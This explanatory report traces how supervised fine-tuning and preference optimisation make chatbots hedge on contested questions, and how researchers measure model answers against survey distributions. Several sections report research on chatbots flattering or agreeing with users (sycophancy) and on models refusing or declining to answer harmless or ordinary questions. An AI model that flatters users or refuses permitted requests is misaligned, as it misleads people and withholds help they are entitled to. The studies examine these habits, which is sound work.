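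The team used two public datasets for SFT. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, supplied about 256,000 English training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000. Its creators gave an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, 175 examples written by people and had it produce more instructions and answers like them.

On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. SFT on Alpaca raised it by only one point, and raised support for immigration by 15 points. The WildChat model was close to its highest level of neutrality after 9% of the training steps. Models trained on WildChat were also consistently more neutral on the other subjects.

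The example answers explain most of this. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for items similar to their test questions and classified them in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% supported the topic. Both datasets' creators wanted models to follow instructions and did not set out to teach opinions, but the examples they used also contained stances.

In a sample of 500 neutral items from WildChat, 62% were refusals to take up the question and 38% were balanced discussions of it. A model that imitated them would answer the 1975 question more often by saying it has no opinions than by weighing both sides. The study doesn't report how the trained models' own neutral answers divided between the two.

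### The gap between preferred and rejected answers

The researchers next applied preference optimisation to the models already trained with SFT. They used two standard datasets, each with about 61,000 comparisons, and three methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the chatbot with a fixed earlier copy. It trains the chatbot to make the preferred answer more likely, per token, than the rejected one by a set margin.

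The table shows the change in neutral answers, in percentage points, after training on the dataset called UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Neutrality fell in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, supportive answers increased by nearly as much as neutral ones fell, while DPO mostly increased opposition on immigration and climate change. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is reasonable for the smallest ones, but a fall of 24 points is more than half the rise that SFT on WildChat had produced on immigration. If the immigration figures in the table describe the same Llama model, its neutrality rose by a net 21 to 28 points from the base model to the finished one, and preference optimisation had reduced that rise.

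This result counts against the idea that preference training in general makes chatbots neutral. It is weaker evidence about the effect of human raters, because the preferences in UltraFeedback come from an AI model's scores. The other dataset, HH-RLHF, records people's choices, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Training on that dataset also left stances on abortion roughly where they were after SFT.

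Bhatia and colleagues suspected that these datasets could do little to change the models' stances. They measured the *value gap*, the difference in stance between the preferred and the rejected answer to the same prompt, and found it was very small for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

A small difference in hedging before and after preference training may be hard to avoid, because developers often collect preferences on answers from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If that model nearly always hedges, raters rarely see a committed answer they could choose instead, so the data contains little evidence of whether they prefer hedging.

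To test whether a wider gap would make a difference, the team had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing answer was. The next table shows the effect on answers about immigration for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, again in percentage points.

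| Method | Support preferred: change in support | Support preferred: change in neutral | Opposition preferred: change in opposition | Opposition preferred: change in neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0 | +1 | +8 | −6 |
| DPO | +53 | −51 | +46 | −40 |
| SimPO | +15 | −12 | +2 | +5 |

DPO removed much of the neutrality that SFT had created. Across all 11 subjects, neutral answers fell by an average of 40 points when the data favoured support and 43 when they favoured opposition. The fall was larger on abortion, at 86 points in one version and 85 in the other, and the model took whichever side the data favoured. A model that is neutral after SFT can therefore still lose that neutrality during DPO if the preferred answers consistently take sides.

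The results still depend on the starting model. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model the same way, support for immigration rose by 56 points in one version, but opposition rose by only 16 in the other. They argue that DPO has more difficulty promoting a stance the model rarely expressed before, as the theory also predicts.

PPO barely changed these models. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its penalty for diverging from the starting model, and reducing the penalty did allow larger changes. But the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference between the three methods comes from the algorithms rather than from other training choices.

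They also report that DPO moved the model further when β was larger, whereas the exact solution to the preference optimisation formula stays closer to the starting model as β grows. Both can be correct, because a training run of fixed length may not reach the exact solution. But the finding is a reason to treat the percentages in the earlier example about 1975 as indications of the direction in which training pushes the model, not as forecasts.

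None of these datasets systematically favoured neutral answers, but *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with data that did. An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, sorted a model's answers by kind, and DPO then trained the model to prefer neutral answers to all others. After this training, 45% of the model's answers were neutral on one set of questions and 96% on another. Preference optimisation can thus make a model's answers neutral when the training data consistently favour neutrality.

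The researchers included that model for comparison and didn't want one like it. They report that it behaved very badly in other ways because it never took a stance. They left out questions in which users describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, because a neutral answer wouldn't do what the user asked.

### Base models and their finished versions

Many studies can compare a model only before and after the whole training process. Tam's comparison of the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, used 84 sentence openings, such as "The Vietnam War was...", on contested policies, science, everyday matters and historical events. It is one of the few studies in which a model, before and after training, receives prompts that call for a judgement about the past.

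To measure partisanship inside the model, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A statistical procedure found the pattern of activity, a little over halfway through the finished model's layers, that best separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Tam then scored every sentence opening by how strongly it produced that pattern, with positive scores on the Republican side.

| | Base model | Finished model |
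| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The finished model's scores cover less than a quarter of the base model's range. This suggests that training made the model react more uniformly to very different subjects. But Tam fitted the score on the finished model and then applied it to the base model, whose internal activity is organised differently. The base model's individual scores therefore do not reliably measure partisanship, and only the spread is comparable.

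Even the smaller spread may have little to do with politics. For 83 of the 84 openings, the component that contributed most to the finished model's score was one that responds to numbered points, cited statistics and a formal tone. Republican members of Congress happened to use that format more in the tweets. The finished model's scores may cluster partly because it was about to write the same kind of structured answer each time.

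The text itself is easier to interpret. Tam doesn't print a completion for the Vietnam War, and the closest published example concerns Donald Trump's first presidency. The base model's completion described it as "a disaster for the environment", while the finished model's described it as "marked by several significant events and controversies" and began a list. According to Tam, the finished model produced neutral text with several perspectives for all 84 openings.

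One of the non-political examples may be more relevant to era comparisons than the political ones. For "The best way to cook a steak is", the base model recommended searing it and finishing it in the oven. The finished model began by calling it "a matter of personal preference" and then listed methods. Tam uses this prompt as a control because both versions give similar cooking advice, but the finished model's reply is also worded as a hedged answer. A single example can't establish that this habit extends to anything described as "best" or "better", but if it does, a chatbot could hedge on 1975 without having learned any rule about politics or history.

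Tam also altered the models' internal activity to push them towards partisan text. This made the base model's writing more partisan, but the finished model's stayed balanced. Earlier work had used stronger methods to get partisan text from the finished model, so Tam concludes that training doesn't remove the model's knowledge of partisan arguments but stops the model from using it under normal conditions. Similarly, a chatbot that hedges about 1975 may still be able to argue for either year.

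The two versions differ partly because the base model was continuing a document while the finished one was answering a user. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model a more similar task in *Whose Side Are You On?* They collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked models to identify the stance in a post, then choose "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure" as their own. In every family they compared, the finished version was neutral more often.

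| Model | Neutral answers, base version | Neutral answers, finished version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make their models politically neutral may explain the rise. Their comparison can't show whether those efforts used example answers, ratings or both. The finished models still chose a non-neutral option most of the time. Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced text for all of Tam's openings but was neutral on only about one post in nine here, probably in part because it was choosing between listed options.

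The new neutrality wasn't very stable either. The researchers worded the question in five ways and measured how often a model gave consistent answers. For Gemma, agreement fell from 60.8% in the base version to 49.5% in the finished one. When they left out "neutral" and "not sure" answers, agreement was about 68% in both versions. So the finished model switched between support and opposition about as often as the base model did, but it often moved between taking a side and staying neutral as the wording changed.

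Finished models don't all acquire the same values along with this neutrality. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and finished versions of models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. The finished Llama model gave more weight to personal preferences than its base version, and Qwen shifted slightly in the same direction, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norms. So two chatbots could hedge equally often on the 1975 question while one stresses new personal freedoms and the other stresses the loss of shared customs.

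### What the training data lean towards

Developers of most chatbots keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data for OLMo 3 and a checkpoint from each training stage. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort samples of these data into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents.

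| Training stage of OLMo 3 7B | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents were less common in the SFT and DPO data than in the pretraining text, but the imbalance between left-leaning and right-leaning documents was much greater. The true imbalance may be greater still, because in a test on news articles that people had labelled, the method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

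The researchers then compared the data with the model's opinions on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration, and law and order. They gave each checkpoint 239 policy statements, varying the wording and repeating the questions to collect 2,160 answers per statement. All the OLMo checkpoints leaned in the same direction on each issue and differed only in how strongly. The base model's stances were weaker, perhaps partly because it has difficulty following instructions.

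Across the eight issues, the correlation between stances in the data and in the model's answers was 0.92 for the main pretraining data and the base model, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. Ceron and colleagues infer that the link already exists after pretraining and grows only slightly later. They add that the correlations don't prove the data caused the opinions. The data from every stage lean the same way on every issue, so a high correlation at one stage can't show that this stage was responsible.

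Their figures for DPO data need care because they give the share of left-leaning documents in the whole dataset, while DPO learns from the contrast between the preferred and the rejected answer. If both answers lean left to the same degree, the comparison doesn't push the model left or right. The difference in political lean between the two answers corresponds to the value gap that Bhatia and colleagues measured.

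The study also can't explain hedging, because its neutral category consists largely of documents with no political content. Its results are more useful for value framing. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, gender equality and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model trained on more left-leaning than right-leaning documents might mention civil rights before churchgoing when it compares 1975 with 2025. If so, the lean would come mostly from text the model was trained to predict or imitate. This remains a guess, because Ceron and colleagues didn't ask any model to compare periods.

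### Evidence from other habits

Researchers have followed some related habits through training more closely than they have followed neutrality. One is *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that the chatbots of the time repeated views that users had stated, and in much of the work that followed, researchers attributed this to preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, point out that few of those studies had checked the earlier stages of training.

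Researchers tested every major checkpoint of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

One test, which comes close to measuring hedging, gives a model open-ended requests for advice and records how often its answers avoid direct guidance. This indirectness jumped at SFT in all three model families. That fits the findings of Bhatia and colleagues, although people asking for advice usually want to know what to do, while someone who asks about 1975 may only want to discuss it.

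In another test, which reuses questions from Perez and colleagues, the model reads a description of a user's background and opinions and then picks one of two positions. A model that scores 50% agrees with the user as often as it disagrees.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
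| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The largest single increase for OLMo 3 came after preference optimisation, during training with checkable rewards, even though such rewards can't be used to grade opinions. A study that attributed every change after SFT to ratings would have misidentified the source of this increase.

Other tests have found a bigger role for preference optimisation. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3 7B agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that agreement with a stated opinion rose after the base stage in all four open models tested. The sharpest increase was in OLMo 3.1 32B, which went from 19 to 42 on the paper's scale at the DPO stage. The conclusion therefore depends on the test, even for the same model, and this may also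 be true of hedging.

An effect of DPO in OLMo 3 wouldn't show what human raters want. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, about 125,000 of the comparisons simply treat an answer from a large Qwen model as better than one from a very small Qwen model. In another 125,000, a GPT model chose between the answers. Training on the first group alone produced more agreement with users than training on the second alone, even though no people had rated the answers.

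Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a similar comparison at full scale. Researchers applied SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the public versions. The two sets of models behaved much alike on a range of safety tests, including how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful.

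The team hadn't expected this, and warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. The tests didn't cover contested opinions or history, but they make it less likely that SFT dominates only in small academic experiments, at least for refusals. A chatbot that refused to say whether life was better under a dictatorship might have learned to refuse from the example answers used in SFT.

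### Answers copied from earlier chatbots

The checkpoint studies suggest that example answers are the main direct source of neutrality in the open models tested. Human ratings could still be an indirect source, because many of the example answers come from other chatbots. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as known for neutral answers that resemble refusals. If OpenAI's raters preferred such answers, GPT-3.5 learned to write them, and a new model then imitated GPT-3.5, a checkpoint study of the new model would show an effect of SFT even though the behaviour began with ratings.

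Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that much of the SFT data for the three models they tested was written by leading chatbots that had already been through preference training. To look for traces of human taste, they measured how strongly different datasets activated a pattern inside the models linked to sycophancy. A separate collection of human preferences activated this pattern less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. This is weak evidence that people's choices weren't the original source, and it concerns agreement with users rather than neutrality.

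Alpaca shows that copying an OpenAI model doesn't always make a chatbot neutral. Its answers came from text-davinci-003, and most of the relevant ones took a supportive stance. But Alpaca consists of tasks for an assistant, while WildChat's users brought up politics and other disputed subjects themselves, which gave GPT-3.5 more occasions to refuse.

The ratings behind GPT-3.5 are also unlikely to have reflected raters' own preferences alone. People who judged answers by their own standards in PRISM and Chatbot Arena gave refusals low marks, so their ratings would probably not have taught a chatbot to refuse so often. OpenAI's reviewers instead worked from guidelines that favoured describing several viewpoints on divisive topics. Refusals made up 62% of the neutral WildChat items, and they therefore look more like a product of company rules, whether those rules shaped the model through ratings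 or example answers. The other 38% discussed the question evenly, which is closer to what raters in other studies liked, so human preferences are a more plausible source for those answers.

Tracing the behaviour further back would require checkpoints and data for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI hasn't published. Researchers can at least keep inherited opinions out of new experiments. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers drew 50,000 examples from the SFT data for Tülu 3 and had an AI judge label each one against a list of 66 values. They removed every example that touched on any of these values, kept 19,748 of the rest, and trained base models on them before applying DPO. This makes it easier to attribute a change in the models' values after DPO to the preference data.

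For the 1975 question, the same procedure would remove examples in which a chatbot weighs freedom against security or progress against tradition, but it might not remove the habit of hedging. An answer that calls the best way to cook a steak "a matter of personal preference" could easily pass a filter for values. A model trained to imitate enough answers like that might still respond that the better era depends on what the user cares about.

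## Chatbot answers measured against survey distributions

Comparing checkpoints shows how training changes a chatbot's answers. To find out whether the change brings them closer to public opinion, researchers ask the chatbot survey questions and compare the distribution of its answers with that of the survey respondents. The result depends on how they obtain the chatbot's distribution, which measure of distance between the two they use, and how they count refusals.

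### Turning answers into a distribution

A survey distribution comes from many people who each answer once, so a researcher needs another way to get a distribution from a single chatbot. The researcher can use repeated sampling, asking about 1975 a hundred times and counting the answers. For forced-choice questions, the researcher can also get the probabilities that some models will begin an answer with "A", "B" or "C", and rescale them to add up to one. A third method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

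These methods can give different results for the same model. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of each country's public. On 37% of the questions, the option to which the model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose. The stated percentages came closer to the real survey shares, but Liu and colleagues treat them as a measure of what a model knows about a group, not of how it answers. A chatbot could correctly report that 44% of people prefer 1975 and never choose 1975 when answering for itself.

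Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap in GPT-4o. When the model answered 100 Pew questions in the role of 100 different Americans, its combined answers were on average 46 points from the real results, by a measure explained below. When it estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 22 points. Repeating a question added little variety, as GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57% of the repeated combinations of role and question.

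This uniformity also occurs outside opinion questions. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, it answered "A" every time. A chatbot that says "2025" in all of 100 conversations may therefore be generally unable to vary its answers, rather than have an unusually strong preference for the present.

### Two measures of distance

*Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of people and of chatbot answers that choose option y, then

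TV(P, Q) = ½ × (sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all the options).

The distance between the chatbot's answer distribution and the survey's runs from 0 when they are identical to 1, or 100 percentage points, when they don't overlap. The probabilities in each distribution must add up to one, but a chatbot about to write "There are good arguments on both sides" gives almost no probability to the letters "A", "B" and "C". *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) shows that without rescaling, such a chatbot gets a distance of about 50 points, which makes it look half right although it would give none of the listed answers. Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one, but the resulting distribution describes answers the chatbot would almost never write.

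Total variation treats any two different options as equally far apart. This is reasonable for a list of unrelated choices, but many survey questions use an ordered scale. *Wasserstein distance* takes the order into account by multiplying the share of answers that must move by how far they must move. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) gives the general definition, which is the lowest total cost of matching one distribution to the other. For N ordered options, each one step apart, this simplifies to

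W(P, Q) = sum of |F(k) − G(k)| for k = 1 to N − 1,

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of people and of chatbot answers at option k or below.

In a 2023 Pew survey, 58% of Americans said life was worse for people like them than it had been 50 years earlier, 19% said it was about the same and 23% said it was better. The table compares these results with three imaginary chatbots, each of which always gives the same answer.

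| Chatbot's only answer | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Worse" | 42 points | 0.65 steps |
| "About the same" | 81 points | 0.81 steps |
| "Better" | 77 points | 1.35 steps |

By total variation, the chatbot that always says "better" is slightly closer to the public than the one that always says "about the same". Wasserstein distance reverses this, because "about the same" is one step nearer to "worse", the answer most people gave. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses Wasserstein distance for this reason and converts it into an alignment score, 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the distance and N is the number of answer options. A perfect match scores 1.

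The Ipsos question is harder to classify. "Neither" could be a midpoint between 1975 and 2025, but someone who has no idea which year was better isn't halfway between the two. Total variation doesn't assume that the answers fall in any order.

### How refusals change the result

Suppose that, when asked the Ipsos question, a chatbot answers "1975" 5% of the time and "2025" 15% of the time, and declines the other 80%. A researcher could count the refusals as "no view" and compare their share with the 32% of people who chose neither year, or drop both groups and rescale the remaining answers to total 100%.

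| | "1975" | "2025" | No view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public, everyone included | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| Chatbot, everything included | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Public, only those who chose a year | 65% | 35% | |
| Chatbot, only answers that chose a year | 25% | 75% | |

The total variation distance is 48 points with refusals included and about 40 points without them, but the two figures measure different things. The first is exactly how much more often the chatbot takes no side than the public does. The second measures how far the chatbot differs from the public in which year it favours when it does choose. If the chatbot instead said "1975" 15% of the time and "2025" 5% of the time, the first figure would still be 48 points, while the second would fall to about 10.

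The figure without refusals is also based on far fewer answers. In 100 conversations this chatbot would choose a year only 20 times, so the 95% confidence interval around its 25% for "1975" would run from about 9% to 49%. In an extreme case, a chatbot that declined 97 times, said "1975" twice and said "2025" once would appear to match the public almost perfectly, differing by only two points, even though it had chosen a year only three times.

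Some researchers place refusals at the middle of a scale. With "1975" scored as 0, no view as 5 and "2025" as 10, the public averages 4.0 and the chatbot 5.5. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that such averages hide differences in how chatbots answer. A chatbot could average 5 by refusing everyone, giving everyone a balanced answer, or telling each side what it wants to hear.

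Published studies handle refusals in incompatible ways. Santurkar and colleagues removed the "Refused" option before calculating distances and compared refusal rates separately. If the last option on a list was a hedge such as "about the same", they gave it the average position of the other options. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares polls with models' estimates of how voters saw the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. It leaves out models that gave no usable percentages. Claude 3 Haiku gave an estimate for Donald Trump but refused to give one for Kamala Harris, so the results for the two candidates cover different sets of models.

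Timoneda instead counts refusal as a separate result, but that category also includes hedged answers, which discuss both sides without taking a position.

### The first comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew's American surveys, and used it to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

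OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, even where Americans were divided. For example, it gave more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden. To see which group's views the answers resembled, the researchers exaggerated each political group's opinions so that the group's most common answer became dominant. The model's answers came close to these exaggerated versions of liberal and moderate opinion. The theory of preference optimisation predicts this pattern, in which a majority view becomes nearly unanimous.

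The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings, though, because the study's "human feedback" category includes models adapted through supervised training as well as reinforcement learning. AI21's alignment score for political moderates barely changed, from 0.810 before adaptation to 0.804 after, while OpenAI's fell from 0.792 for the base model davinci to 0.705 for text-davinci-003. So adapting a model to human preferences didn't always move its answers away from the public's, although AI21's earlier model may already have had some similar training.

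Even the models trained on feedback rarely refused in this forced-choice format, with rates as low as 1% to 2%.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, the series that asked people in 38 countries about life 50 years earlier. The published results combine many subjects and don't report comparisons with the past separately. The researchers tested one Anthropic model trained with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, which uses written principles. They measured the similarity between the model's answers and the survey responses as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, the measure Elle later applied to reward models.

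The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. On some questions, the model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer where people were divided. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

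Another question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave 67% of its probability to "Depends on the situation" and less than 1% to "Morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose. This resembles hedging on an era comparison, except that the hedge was a listed option. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model stereotyped Russians, giving "Morally unacceptable" 74%, more than twice its real share.

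Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. The result counts against the idea that more preference training steadily moves a model's answers towards one country's views. It doesn't show whether the extra training made the answers less varied.

### What a good score means

Later models score better, but their scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared models with survey responses from 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 0.86 out of 1 for alignment. The study used percentages that the models stated, so this score reflects GPT-5's estimates of opinion more than the answers it would give a user.

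Mongolia scored surprisingly high in that study, and the researchers suggested that models had learned about the country indirectly, from regional media or text in other languages. *Speak vs. Know*, by the same team, offers a simpler explanation. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and so are models' stated percentages, so the two match well even if a model knows little about Mongolia.

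The same problem would affect the 1975 question, because a 44/24/32 split is close to even thirds. A program that picked among the three answers at random would be only 11 points from the public by total variation, far closer than the chatbot that declines 80% of the time. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(public, model) / TV(public, even split)).

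A perfect match scores 100 and an even split scores 0. The chatbot in the example would score −350. Hu and colleagues avoid such extreme scores by averaging the denominator over a whole dataset. They tested 45 models on questions from 20 datasets. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than an even split.

A perfect match isn't a realistic target, because a second survey of the same public would give slightly different results. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average Wasserstein distance for 22 American groups on OpinionQA questions. It was 0.031 between samples of real respondents and 0.178 between the respondents and an even split across the answer options. Llama 3 70B reached 0.138 with its best prompt. Training it directly on survey results cut this to 0.094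 on questions it hadn't seen.

Newer models still miss the spread of opinion, though in different ways. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted survey respondents' views on vaccines. 43% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but GPT-5.4-mini predicted 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 14% and Gemini 3 Flash 28%. GPT-5.4-mini put 86% of people in the middle category, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread its predictions too widely on another question.

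### How far training narrows the answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that finished versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 matched human distributions worse than their base models did, largely because they concentrated on too few answers. Hu and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided, as they clearly are on the Ipsos question. Part of the difference Hu and colleagues found could come from their method, because they used option probabilities for base models and stated percentages for finished ones.

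Jang and colleagues tracked the narrowing of OLMo 2's answers through each training stage. They told the model what distribution to produce, such as a fair coin flip or a 70/30 split, and measured how far its answers were from that target.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average total variation distance from the target |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 24 points |
| After SFT | 32 points |
| After DPO | 41 points |
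| After checkable rewards | 44 points |

SFT and DPO each added about nine points, so preference optimisation contributed substantially but wasn't the only cause. Mistral 7B's average distance rose from 20 points to 45 even though its developer describes the finished version as trained with SFT and no RLHF, so preference optimisation isn't necessary for the increase. The tests used numbers and letters instead of opinions, so they show a general loss of variety rather than a change in the model's views.

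Further training also doesn't have to cause this loss. *Spectrum Tuning* introduces a training method designed to preserve variety. Models trained with it matched human distributions at least as well as base models did in 20 of 21 comparisons.

### The range of preferences in five countries

A survey shows what people think about an issue, but people can also differ in the values they want a chatbot's answer to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the range of those preferences with the range of answers that models write. The study also produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons.

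The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and picked a favourite from four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three so that one was balanced and two expressed opposite values. Most sets of answers contrasted either traditional and religious values with secular ones, or physical and economic security with personal autonomy.

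In every country, people's choices were spread widely around the balanced position. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and a GPT-4o judge placed the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the secular and autonomous side, which contained only 41% of the people's scores. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards tradition and security in Hindi.

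The method probably explains some of the difference in spread between people's scores and models' scores. Each person's score averages fewer requests than a model's, so people's scores vary more by chance. People also chose among answers written to contrast with one another, while models answered as they normally would. But chance can't easily explain why so many models fell on the same side.

These results also help explain the limits of ratings. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one stressing security 30% of the time. A rater who would prefer such an answer usually can't choose it. In tests with PRISM, standard training methods largely failed to teach models these preferences because the available answers were too similar. Asking one model to write four answers with "diverse values"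 raised the figures to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for those stressing security.

Preference training could therefore preserve a narrow set of values without having created it. A rater who judges 1975 by religious life or secure jobs might have to choose between two answers that both start with personal freedom, and the rating would record which one they disliked less. This is a plausible extension of Zhang and colleagues' results, but they used everyday requests rather than disputes about history.

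### Whether a survey is the right yardstick

A chatbot's distance from public opinion is a fault only if the chatbot ought to match the public. Liu and colleagues, who compared 66 countries and regions, argue that no model can match every country at once and propose the average human distribution as the ideal goal. *Demographic Pluralism* makes a narrower case for matching the public in tasks such as estimating a survey result.

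An average fits some countries much worse than others. A chatbot that reproduced Ipsos's 30-country result exactly would be 13 points from the French distribution and 25 points from the South Korean one. There is a similar problem with time. On 75 World Values Survey questions repeated between 2005 and 2022, models came closest to the most recent opinions. A chatbot that matches today's public may also judge 1975 by today's values. The survey can't show how people in 1975 judged their own time, because it began in 1981.

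Santurkar and colleagues describe their measure as a probe that helps developers notice when a model misrepresents a group. They reject using it as a target, and warn that a model that matched human opinion perfectly could reproduce human prejudices. Stray and colleagues add that researchers who compare models with surveys haven't argued that the public's distribution of opinion is neutral.

Jonathan Stray, who led that study, proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from every side. He bases this on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in terms that the participants would accept. People can approve of an answer that isn't their favorite if they agree that it represents their view among others.

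By this standard, the 44% who chose 1975 and the 24% who chose 2025 have an equal claim to a fair account. The survey is still useful for deciding which views to include. Stray would include views that many people hold or that affect many people, but admits that the cutoff is hard to set. For example, he says constant hedging about whether the earth is flat would be tiresome because the answer is well established. A refusal would pass a test that only measured slant, but it does badly by this standard because it includes nobody's perspective.

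Researchers can also measure description directly. Wu and Bodhwani define *coverage* as the share of people's views that an answer includes, and *validity* as the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. Suppose the reference list is the seven aspects of life in the Ipsos survey, and a chatbot compares 1975 with 2025 on five points, four of which are on the list. Its coverage is 4/7, or 57%, and its validity is 4/5, or 80%. Neither figure depends on whether the chatbot says which year was better, so a hedged answer can score well or badly. The figures also don't capture value framing, because a point counts in full whether it gets a paragraph or half a sentence.

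Facts need a different standard because the public can be wrong about them, as it was about life expectancy. Stray argues that good evidence should be allowed to change people's minds. A chatbot trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide information or argue against it. Timoneda similarly uses a neutral range in the middle of the scale as the target for abortion, but the scientific consensus as the target for climate change.

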